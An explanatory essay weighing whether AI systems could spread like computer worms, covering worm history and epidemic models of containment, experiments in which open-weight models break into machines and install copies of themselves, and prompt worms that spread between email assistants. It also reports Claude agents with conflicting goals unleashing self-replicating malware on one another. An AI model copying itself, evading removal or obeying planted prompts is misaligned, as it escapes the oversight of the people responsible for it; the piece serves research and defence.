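Car makers recall cars with bad brakes, and AI companies might be able to do the same with a faulty model, and do it faster if they host the model themselves. The provider can switch off every customer's access in an afternoon, or keep the service running by restoring last month's version. Restoring the old version would have fixed the hospital group's dosing problem as soon as someone found it.

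Going back to an earlier version would not help if every version shared the fault. The provider would then have to stop the service, and customers who depended on it would resist. Someone also has to find the fault first. Drivers notice bad brakes, but in the first failure scenario Christiano describes, the police statistics look better than ever, so nobody asks for a recall.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model. They can publish a corrected version and ask people to install it, but they may not know who has the old version, and a criminal who prefers the old version will keep it. Recalling a hosted model therefore helps only until an open-weight model becomes as capable.

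### Could wide use be how it gets out?

Someone who holds the pathogen view can accept nearly all of this and answer that the escape comes later, just as a garden plant can become invasive after people have planted it in thousands of gardens. METR's list of what a self-spreading system must be able to do begins with getting money and computing power. A commercial agent may already have a payment method, passwords and a computer to work on, because its owner supplied them.

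Wide use also gives rare behavior many chances to occur. Suppose a model tries to copy itself without permission once in ten million uses. Ten laboratory trials would almost certainly miss this, and a million probably would too. If 1.2 billion people each used the model once a week, there would be about 120 attempts every week. Most would fail because a chatbot without tools cannot install anything, but more could succeed as people connect more agents.

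This reply is weaker for hosted models, because OpenAI could cut off any copy of a dot that relied on its service. It is stronger for an open-weight agent on a company's own server, because the weights are on the same machine or close by and the company already has hardware that can run them. If the agent began to spread, it would start with working passwords inside an organisation that suppliers and customers trust, whereas a program attacking from outside would first have to get in.

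## What do computer worms show about software that spreads by itself?

The first programs called worms were meant to be useful. Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center had more than 100 Alto computers on one network, and many sat idle at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes software that put these machines to work. A worm had several segments, each running on its own computer. A segment checked whether other computers were free and sent a copy of the program to any that were. The segments stayed in contact, and if one disappeared, the others started a replacement on another computer.

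Shoch and Hupp's worms showed a cartoon of the day on people's screens, ran an alarm clock that telephoned its users, and divided the work of drawing an animation among computers. The two had designed them carefully. A worm could not take over a computer that was running another program, because the computer had to accept a request to restart. The worms also had no code for writing to a disk, so they could not damage files on a disk that someone had left in the drive.

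One night the researchers left a small worm running on a few machines, and the next morning they found that dozens of computers had crashed. They guessed that a copy of the program had become corrupted and crashed every machine it reached. The worm's surviving segments then tried to replace the lost ones using other machines, which crashed too. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, so the researchers couldn't switch everything off by hand. But they had been vaguely worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. They broadcast a packet, a small unit of network data, that made every segment halt. This stopped the worm but left 100 crashed machines around the building.

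A loose cable could also make a worm multiply. If a fault separated the segments of a two-segment worm, each treated the other as lost and replaced it, so there were two worms when the connection came back. Shoch and Hupp wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could shut down any worm that grew past a limit. After the early trouble their worms ran without problems, one of them for over a month. It helped a great deal that one organisation owned all the machines and that the builders wanted to be able to stop the worms.

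### The worms that followed

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread to several thousand computers on the early internet. It destroyed no files. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven, in case an administrator had faked the answer. Copies accumulated until the computers could do nothing else. Morris had no equivalent of the Xerox stop packet, and when a friend posted instructions for killing the worm, the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, calls it the first malicious worm, though most of the harm came from a bad guess about how often it should copy itself.

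The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. The first version hardly spread, because every copy used the same "random" numbers and so tried the same list of addresses. A week later someone released an almost identical version that corrected this, and it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Anyone who had judged the danger by how little the first version spread would have badly underestimated it.

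In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted at least 75,000 infected machines, all running Microsoft database software. Slammer probably infected fewer machines than Code Red, but it spread far too quickly for anyone to intervene. Like the Morris worm, it did nothing deliberately destructive, but its traffic put cash machines out of action and led airlines to cancel flights.

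Later that year, somebody tried to fight one worm with another. Welchia, also called Nachi, entered Windows computers through a flaw that the Blaster worm was using, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. The idea was about 30 years old. Shoch and Hupp describe Reaper, a program that moved through the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, looking for copies of a program called Creeper and logging them out. Welchia had some success, and a post on a network operators' mailing list, *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, gives it as an example of a new worm supplanting an old one. But its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic, and it changed computers without their owners' permission. People might one day accept such side effects to stop hostile AI agents, but a defensive worm would still spread without permission.

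The WannaCry worm encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and demanded payment to restore them. It disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. A patch helps only the people who install it, and a hospital may have good reasons to wait, for example if a scanner works only with an old version of Windows.

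A month later, NotPetya first reached many of its victims as an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that firms needed to file their taxes. It then spread through their networks by itself, as a pathogen would. Guan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide.

### How fast does a worm spread?

The number of infected computers grows much like the number of cases in an epidemic. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled Code Red with a standard equation for diseases that anyone can catch from anyone. With a term added for removing the worm, the equation is:

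da/dt = K a (1 − a) − m a

Here *a* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and *t* is time in hours. *K* is the number of machines that each infected machine infects per hour at the start, when few are infected. Later, more attempts hit machines that are already infected, so each one infects only K(1 − a) new machines per hour. Owners clean or disconnect infected machines at a rate of *m* per hour, so a machine stays infected for 1/m hours on average. If owners take half an hour on average, m is 2.

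At the start, a is close to zero and the number of infected machines grows at a rate of K − m, so the worm spreads if K is larger than m. Dividing K by m gives the reproduction number, the average number of new copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. If this number is below one, the outbreak dies out.

Staniford and colleagues estimated that K, the number of machines each infected machine initially infects per hour, was 1.8 on the day of the main Code Red outbreak. At that rate, if nobody removes the worm, the number of infected machines at first doubles every ln 2/1.8 hours, or 23 minutes, and a worm starting from one machine infects half of 360,000 machines in about seven hours. The real outbreak started at about 10:00 Universal Time and, by their fit, reached its halfway point just before 17:00, so this very simple model matches the timing well.

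Suppose that owners clean each infected machine after an hour on average, which makes m equal to 1. That is too slow to stop the worm. If half of all owners had installed the repair beforehand, the worm's random attempts would hit a vulnerable machine half as often, and K would fall to 0.9, which is less than m.

| | Nobody has patched | Half have patched |
|---|---|---|
| New victims per infected machine per hour (K) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
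| Doubling time if nobody removes the worm | 23 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Reproduction number if removal takes an hour (K/m) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| What happens early on if removal takes an hour | Infections double every 52 minutes | Infections halve about every 7 hours |

Patching half the machines therefore also helps to protect the other half, as vaccination does. Without removal, though, it only slows the worm down.

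Code Red provided a rough test of this. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at the end of 19 July, but computers with wrong clocks still ran it, and on 1 August it began to spread widely again. This time K was about 0.7. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. The worm still spread widely because few owners were removing it within hours. Moore, Shannon and claffy counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, less than a quarter below the July figure, so the fall in K may overstate how many systems had been patched.

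A worm can also persist indefinitely even though owners keep cleaning their machines. The equation assumes that a cleaned machine becomes vulnerable again, which fits Code Red well. Restarting a computer erased the worm but left the flaw, and some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. With K at 1.8 and m at 1, infections level off at 1 − m/K, or 44% of the vulnerable machines.

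The equation also assumes that any machine can reach any other. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie studied networks in which each machine can infect only those it is connected to. They also found a threshold, dependent on how densely connected the network is, below which a small outbreak stays small. A company that stops its reception computers from contacting its payroll server therefore makes an outbreak easier to control, even if every computer still has the same flaw.

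Famous worms are a biased sample, because people forget the ones that die out. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) found that many computer viruses fail to thrive and that even the successful ones spread much more slowly than some people had claimed. This is only partly reassuring about worms, because a virus usually needs somebody to open a file or pass on a disk, while a worm can try thousands of machines within an hour.

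### Can defenders react in time?

The number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds during its first minute, according to Moore and colleagues. Code Red, an earlier worm, had to wait for an answer from each address it tried. Slammer fitted into a single packet that needed no answer, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Early on, infected computers each sent about 4,000 copies a second on average.

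The doubling time of 8.5 seconds may be slightly too long. The same analysis estimates that each infected machine found 7 new victims a minute, and treats the two figures as equivalent. But 60 seconds divided by 7, about 8.5 seconds, is the time one machine needs to find one victim. Since each victim then starts searching too, the number of infected machines would double in about 6 seconds. The analysis also gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes instead of 23, and the same calculation would account for most of that difference.

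Slammer spread too fast for people to stop it. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. To keep its reproduction number below one just by disconnecting infected machines, people would have had to disconnect each one within about 8.5 seconds of infection.

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out how fast and how widespread a defence against worms would need to be. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making 10 attempts per second to infect others. They measured its spread after 24 hours, using the level that 95% of simulated outbreaks stayed within so that the result didn't depend on luck.

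One study compared two defences against a computer worm. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains a recognisable piece of the worm. If every network took part and all of them learned of each infection at once, blacklisting could hold the worm to 1% of the vulnerable machines only if it reacted within 20 minutes. Content filtering could achieve the same result with a reaction time of up to two hours, because one description of the worm was enough to block every copy.

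The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number. In the simulation, an infected machine infected about three others an hour, or one every 20 minutes. If blacklisting took longer than that, the average infected machine had already infected another by the time it was blocked.

Defenders had much less time to contain faster worms. At 100 attempts per second, they had to react within 3 minutes if they used blacklisting, or 18 minutes if they used content filtering, to keep the worm to 10% of the vulnerable machines. At 1,000 attempts per second, they had only about 2 minutes even with content filtering, and Slammer made several thousand attempts per second.

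Those figures assume that everyone takes part. When Moore and colleagues put filters that reacted in two hours at the edge of 75% of customer networks, the Code Red-like worm still infected over 25% of vulnerable computers in a day. Filters at the largest internet providers worked better, because traffic between other networks passes through them. When the 40 largest took part, the worm infected less than 5% of vulnerable computers.

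Filters at the 100 largest providers covered 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a faster worm making 100 attempts per second could still infect 18% of the vulnerable machines through the remaining routes, however quickly the filters reacted. Containing a fast worm after release therefore requires automatic defences that are already in place and cover almost the whole internet.

Defenders can also slow a worm down. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how many new machines each computer may contact per second, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten with little effect on ordinary use. They object that the worm would still grow exponentially, which is true if nobody removes it. But a tenfold cut would reduce Code Red's K from 1.8 to 0.18, and owners could then stop it by cleaning each machine within about five and a half hours. Slowing the spread and removing copies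 work much better together than either does alone.

### Why did people not switch off what the worms infected?

The pathogen view describes the worms' behavior very well. They copied themselves without anyone's permission, and people could rarely stop them once an outbreak began. But a worm also needs a system to infect, and these worms infected products that people wanted to keep.

A product's popularity affects K in the equation. A worm that picks addresses at random finds twice as many victims if twice as many machines run the vulnerable software, so K doubles. For this reason, Staniford and colleagues expected worm authors to concentrate on widely used software. Some owners may not have known they were running the vulnerable web server, since Windows 2000 Server installed it by default. Moore, Shannon and claffy found that Code Red mostly infected home and small-business users, although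 public attention went to large companies.

In principle, people could have ended the Code Red outbreak by switching off every Microsoft web server, but this would also have taken down the websites on those servers. Slammer was easy to block with a filter because it used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few essential services needed. If it had used the port for web pages or the one for looking up internet addresses, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm, according to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The hospital group with the faulty assistant had the same problem, since its pharmacies could not work without the assistant.

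When Microsoft repaired a flaw that worms could use, the same repair worked on every computer with that version of the software, whereas doctors have no equivalent for a disease. Repairs for the flaws used by Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all existed before those outbreaks. Guan and colleagues think patching the fixed set of flaws a worm relies on has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. NotPetya casts doubt on this claim because it also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to patched ones. Patching a fixed set of flaws would do even less to stop an AI worm that could work out a new attack for each machine.

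Laboratory isolation would have done little to stop most of these worms, because it restrains only people who want to avoid a release. Shoch and Hupp would probably have accepted stricter rules after finding 100 crashed machines. But whoever wrote Code Red wanted it to spread, and needed only a computer and knowledge of a published flaw. Inspectors could not have checked a short list of laboratories, as they can for smallpox.

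The history of worms may make dangerous AI seem easier to remove than it would be, because worms were separate from the products they infected. An owner could delete Code Red and keep the web server, losing nothing useful. If a company's AI agent began to copy itself, the copies might be running the same model that did the company's accounts, and removing the danger could mean giving up the product as well.

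### What did institutions do about worms?

In 2001 the response to worms was still very informal. In *Code-Red*, Staniford (2001) described his first model of the outbreak as "late night, hasty math". He posted it to a security mailing list in the middle of the night after the outbreak. He and his colleagues later observed that people had identified worms mainly by discussing them on a few mailing lists, which took hours at best. An attacker could also have knocked out the lists.

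They proposed a national or international centre modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It would run sensors across the internet, keep experts on call to analyse new worms, and distribute descriptions of the worms so that filters could block them. They admitted that the plan raised hard questions about privacy, who would control the filters, and who would pay for any damage the filters caused. The centre would also have to decide how much to publish, because a worm's author could read its reports too.

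Governments built only part of this. The US Defense Department had already funded a response team after the Morris worm, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports and helped victims of attacks. Many countries and companies set up similar teams. These teams warn people and coordinate repairs but do not run automatic filters for the whole internet. According to the mailing-list post about Santa Fe, many internet providers generally treated worms as a network capacity problem, since they could not repair their customers' computers.

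After the Code Red worm, it took 16 days for most owners to remove the flaw, and thousands still had it six weeks later. Moore and colleagues wrote in *Internet Quarantine* that a central authority would need more trust and coordination than existed at the time to install repairs automatically across hundreds of thousands of organisations. Many people now let Microsoft, Apple and Google do almost that, though each company updates mainly its own products. In 2004 Microsoft also began turning on the Windows firewall by default, so that computers refused most uninvited connections. These measures made the products safer without taking them away from anyone. But automatic updating also lets whoever controls the update reach every customer at once, which is how attackers first distributed NotPetya.

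Some people who released worms were punished, but others were never identified or brought to trial. A US court convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine. Nobody has publicly identified Slammer's author. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but they have not stood trial. The threat of prosecution has much less effect on an army than it may have on a student with a career to lose.

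Researchers also keep live worms to study, usually on isolated machines. The proposed centre would have had a laboratory for this and an archive of earlier worms. Access to worm code has varied a lot. Several analyses of Slammer's code soon appeared on public websites, which helped defenders and did little harm because the worm was already everywhere. Guan and colleagues ran their AI worm only on a sealed virtual network, and they restrict its code to their own team while their university sets up a process for vetting other researchers. This is the closest that worm research comes to a high-security biology laboratory. The restrictions make sense here, as they do for smallpox, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for the worm or the virus.

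Guarding dangerous software can fail, however. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a tool for breaking into Windows that security researchers widely attribute to the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and WannaCry appeared about a month later. A patch was already available by then, but no one could undo the tool's publication.

Governments did not respond to these worms by requiring a general licence to write or sell software. Even Staniford and colleagues suggested only that their centre check applications for resistance to worms, perhaps with some help from legislation. Licensing every programmer would have burdened millions of people to stop a handful, who would probably have ignored the requirement. The worms were also survivable. Slammer could have been written to erase the databases it infected, and governments might have been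 less patient if it had been. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 did eventually set security requirements for most software and connected devices, but it lets most manufacturers assess their own products.

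## Can today's AI systems copy themselves from machine to machine?

Several AI systems have copied themselves between machines in tests, but the researchers always removed some of the obstacles. To spread without help, a system has to break into another machine, copy the model's weights onto it, start the model there, and leave a copy that can repeat the process. Tests since 2024 have covered different parts of this sequence, so a headline about AI replicating itself may refer to an agent that copied files onto a machine it already controlled, or to one that spent a week moving through an unfamiliar network.

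### From separate skills to a working copy

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how many of the necessary skills models already had. Their test, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. UK AISI ran the tasks in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers. Some tasks required an agent to set up copies of itself across a network, and the testers checked whether a copy could then do the same. The five models succeeded at many of the tasks, but Black and colleagues concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

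High scores on separate tasks can overstate an AI system's ability to copy itself. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeds 7% of the time would score 52%. Outside a test, a failed attempt may alert somebody. To copy itself, an agent also has to complete several steps in a row. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, all five work only 33% of the time.

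Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested whether models could copy themselves completely, under easier conditions, in December 2024. They told two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, to replicate themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that one made a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and the other in nine. When programs conflicted, the models often shut down the conflicting ones or restarted the machine. In 2025 the same group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

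The researchers had given these agents access to the machine, so they did not have to break in. An ordinary script can also copy files, but the interesting result was that the models worked out the steps themselves and dealt with problems nobody had prepared them for. This skill is useful for a system administrator, and a spreading AI would also need it once it had access to a machine.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

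In May 2026, Air and colleagues, from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the break-in and the copying together. The agent ran on one machine, and a second ran a web application with a planted weakness. The agent had to find the weakness, take control of the second machine, transfer the weights and start the model. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions.

Claude and GPT models run on their providers' machines and can't access their own weights, so these models installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The Qwen models installed copies of themselves. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

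| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Runs | Took full control of the machine | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

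Most of the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from improvement at something close to routine computer administration, rather than at hacking. Opus 4 had already taken control of the machine every time, but it usually failed afterwards, when it had to move a very large file and get the model running. A developer could hardly hold back skill at administration, because it is a large part of what customers pay for.

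Air and colleagues also say that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of runs. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.4 had to install the larger Qwen model, which needs two data-centre processors, while Qwen3.6-27B installed its own smaller weights on one. Leaving out refusals also raises some models' success rates. GPT-5.4's 12 successes were 33% of the runs in which it cooperated but only 15% of all its runs. Although 33% is the better measure of capability, somebody who simply asked would get a success rate closer to 15%.

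To test whether a copy could make further copies, the team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. It broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed the instruction to the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, whose copy then did the same to the fourth. Each target had a different weakness, and no one intervened. The team ended the experiment after these three copies, which took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each.

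The agents did not have to look for targets, because each machine's settings pointed to the next one. One successful chain is also little evidence of how often chains succeed. If a third of attempts work, three in a row will work about one time in 27. In a related test where the agent itself had to launch the next attack, Qwen3.5-122B left a working copy in 2 of 32 runs. But a worm doesn't need an unbroken run of successes, since a copy that fails can try again. Whether it spreads depends on its reproduction number.

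### A week inside an imitation company

A team led from the University of Toronto came closer to measuring that. Guan and colleagues released their AI worm into a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They gave the worm no information about the network's layout or each machine's flaws.

The team did this 15 times and let the worm run by itself for seven days each time. On average it found 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. In some runs the copies reached a seventh generation.

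The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor. Evaluators had previously dismissed models of this size as too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues made up for much of the weakness with a harness, a program that gives the model tools and manages its work. Their harness split the job into stages, kept notes, supplied technical facts the model lacked and made it drop plans that kept failing. They conclude that evaluators who test a model without a good harness can badly underestimate what it could do for an attacker.

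Even with this help, only 44% of attempts to exploit a weakness worked. Most failures came from faulty code, after the model had chosen a reasonable approach. Clark multiplies the success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and installing a copy, and gets about 37% for a full attack. That was enough for the worm to spread because several copies were running, and when one stopped attacking a difficult machine, another could try it later. Failures only delayed the worm, but they would have had worse consequences for it on a network that somebody was watching.

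The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself, so the team wrote tools that handled most of the installation. With these tools, 88% of installations succeeded on machines the model had taken over.

The 61.8% figure is for copies of the agent, which did not each carry a model. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a suitable processor. The team let all the copies share a pool of processors so that several experiments could run at once. In separate tests, copying the model worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The team accepts that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than if it had started with a single processor.

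Three extra machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, that information included working instructions, so the worm was applying other people's discoveries. Even so, a worm that can use a flaw within days of its publication would leave owners much less time to install a patch than the two months WannaCry's victims had.

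### How does its speed compare with older worms?

The Toronto worm grew from one copy to an average of 21.4 in seven days, including the original that the team released. That is 4.4 doublings (log₂ 21.4), or one every 38 hours on average. The worm reached half the network in about five days, doubling every 29 hours on average over that period.

| | Slammer (2003) | Code Red (2001) | Toronto AI worm (2026) |
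|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 6 to 8.5 seconds | 23 minutes | 29 to 38 hours, on average |
| Average time within which owners must remove each copy to stop the spread | 8.5 to 12 seconds | 33 minutes | 42 to 55 hours |

The AI worm's doubling time was therefore at least 12,000 times as long as Slammer's, whose published value of 8.5 seconds may be slightly too high. The figures in the last column are rough because the growth was not exponential. Guan and colleagues found that the number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first and then more slowly. If it rose in a straight line until half the network was infected, the worm added about 3.3 machines a day. At that rate, it would go from one copy to two in about 7 hours, but from 8 to 16 in about two and a half days. Extra copies contributed less to the spread than they would have in an older worm, perhaps because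 they shared processors and the easy targets ran out. Defenders would have had less time to respond at the beginning than the table suggests.

Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's slow pace to the time spent running its model, which it called hundreds of times for each target. Faster processors and better models would shorten that time.

A worm that carries its model is also slowed by its size. Slammer was a single packet of 404 bytes. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's test took up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Transferring it at 100 megabits per second takes about 2 hours 40 minutes. If each copy sent its weights to one machine at a time, the number of copies could not double faster than that, however quickly the worm broke in. A connection ten times faster would cut the minimum doubling time to about 16 minutes, still much slower than Slammer.

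Such a transfer is also easy to notice. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". His objection is strongest for an ordinary office, where such transfers are rare, though few office computers could run the model anyway.

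The Toronto design partly avoids the problem. Machines without a suitable processor received only the small agent program, and sent their questions to infected machines that had one. This reduces the number of large transfers but makes most copies depend on a few machines. Guan and colleagues stress that the copies switch to another processor when one disappears. But if defenders found and shut down all five machines with suitable processors in the network, and blocked connections to any outside it, the remaining copies would have no model to use.

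### Could cheap home devices run such a worm?

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether a worm could run without data-centre processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central machine to switch off.

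In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) describes how researchers first split a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters (learned numbers) across 15 Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, and none had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran a piece. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second.

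At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 43 minutes. Suppose a worm needs 300 answers of 200 tokens each to get into one device. The 15 boxes would need nearly two days per device, so capturing the 15 more needed for a second working group would take almost four weeks. A doubling time of days is therefore plausible only if the devices are much easier to enter than the Toronto machines, or if one solution works on many of them. The second is quite possible, because identical cheap devices often share the same flaw.

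In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Nolan reports that success at this kind of task rose from 45% to as much as 84% when models left notes for later copies. The copies therefore improved without any change to their weights.

To test the spreading itself, the researchers placed a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the process. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two limits that Zhou and Freeman state. The devices required no login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it.

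Switching off that server would have stopped the spread. So a large model spread between devices that could not run it, and a small model ran on real devices without spreading, but nobody showed one model doing both. Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They call this a rough estimate, and it concerns performance in the simplified test, so a model that met the forecast would still have to get past real logins.

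Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, his reasons were that the testing software launched the programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Zhou and Freeman's post had already acknowledged the lack of a password. Kurtzer's objections are a good answer to the headline, but they don't refute the narrower results.

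Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also saw "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Anthropic sells AI, and warning about powerful models can also advertise them. But people with no stake in Anthropic's sales expect something similar. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates models for laboratories and governments, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have started to worry seriously around the following summer, a difference of only months.

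Michael Bailey, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to appear. He told Engadget that the break-in in Anthropic's network was trivial, and that "self-replicating" is partly the wrong term for a model split into pieces across many devices. He compares the threat to Mirai, which in 2016 turned home routers and cameras into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one attacker. Its attack on an internet directory company left many people unable to reach Amazon, Reddit and other sites.

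Mirai already worked on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind. Bailey thinks AI could take over that work, which would make existing kinds of attack easier without creating new ones. Many more attackers could then use the existing kinds. This is probably the most useful way to read Anthropic's results.

### How much of this would work on a defended network?

O'Reilly called Palisade's test environment "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues agree that their targets were easy and lacked the usual layers of defence, but reply that their main contribution is demonstrating the copying after a break-in, and that other research shows models getting better at breaking in. Their answer is reasonable, but because the targets were easy, the 81% doesn't measure how often models would succeed against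 real companies.

The same problem affects the Toronto result more seriously, because the worm may not have been able to spread at all without easy targets. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, and any machine could contact any other. The 29-hour doubling time means that each copy made a new one about every 42 hours. If owners removed each copy after 10 days on average, about as long as companies typically take to detect an intruder, each would make between five and six others before it was removed, so the worm would still spread easily.

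Now suppose that only one machine in twenty is weak, and the worm spends as long on the sound machines as on the weak ones. It then finds victims at a twentieth of the rate, and each copy makes about 0.3 others before it is removed, so the outbreak dies out. If copies are removed after 10 days, the outbreak grows only when more than roughly one machine in six is weak. These are rough estimates, and a clever worm would learn to abandon sound machines quickly. Still, the share of weak machines matters so much that an experiment in which every machine is weak cannot establish whether a worm would keep spreading where fewer are.

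Guan and colleagues say that these limits reflect how mature their worm was, and that the new kind of threat remains. They are right that a program can now choose its own attacks, copy itself and run on hijacked processors. Nobody has publicly tested whether it could sustain an outbreak in a well-run network.

The systems may be more capable than these experiments showed. The Toronto team left out anything that would have helped the worm hide, and Palisade used general-purpose harnesses without tuning them for the task. Both teams used open-weight models much smaller than the leading hosted ones. A criminal group with more time and fewer scruples could improve on all three.

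The researchers also told the systems to spread. That matters little if the danger is a person who releases a worm on purpose, since that person would give the same instruction, but it matters a lot if the danger is an agent that spreads on its own initiative. Some evidence suggests that an explicit instruction may not always be needed. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model conflicting jobs on a shared program, and SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the copies used self-replicating malware against one another. Releasing such malware is much less significant than a model copying its own weights, but either would be unwelcome from an assistant asked to rewrite code.

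Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that the likelihood of AI spreading autonomously is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). The experiments do not support a much more exact estimate than that. O'Reilly said in May that he knew of no case in which anyone had used a locally run language model this way outside a test.

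### Worms made of text

News reports sometimes use "AI worm" in a different sense, to mean a malicious prompt that spreads between AI systems. For example, an email might contain instructions addressed to any AI assistant that reads it. A badly protected assistant may follow them and copy the text into emails it sends, which other assistants then read. Guan and colleagues describe RAGworm, an experimental prompt that spread between email assistants in this way. A second example, AgentWorm (March 2026), spreads between agents.

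A prompt worm spreads between AI assistants that their owners already choose to run. The prompt makes each assistant misbehave and pass the prompt on, but the model doesn't copy itself. The worm therefore doesn't need stolen processors or a large data transfer. It might be a page of text, and it could spread as fast as assistants read and answer messages.

The prompt's reproduction number depends on which assistants people use. If each infected assistant writes to ten people, and two of them have assistants that obey the prompt, each infection causes two more. If an update protects three quarters of the vulnerable assistants, the number falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. The provider of a popular hosted assistant could make that update for every customer at once, whereas Code Red's victims had to repair their own machines. But a popular assistant also gives the prompt many identical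 targets.

A prompt worm spreads by itself, like a pathogen, but only through AI products that people have connected to their email and other services. Isolating the most advanced models in a laboratory would not affect its spread.

### What were the copies running on?

In all these experiments, the copies that ran their own model used one with open weights. Fudan's models came from Meta and Alibaba, Palisade's self-copying models were Alibaba's Qwen, and the Toronto worm used a model that anyone could download. Opus 4.6 was by far the best at installing copies in Palisade's test, but it installed a Qwen model rather than its own weights, and Anthropic could have cut off access to Opus halfway through.

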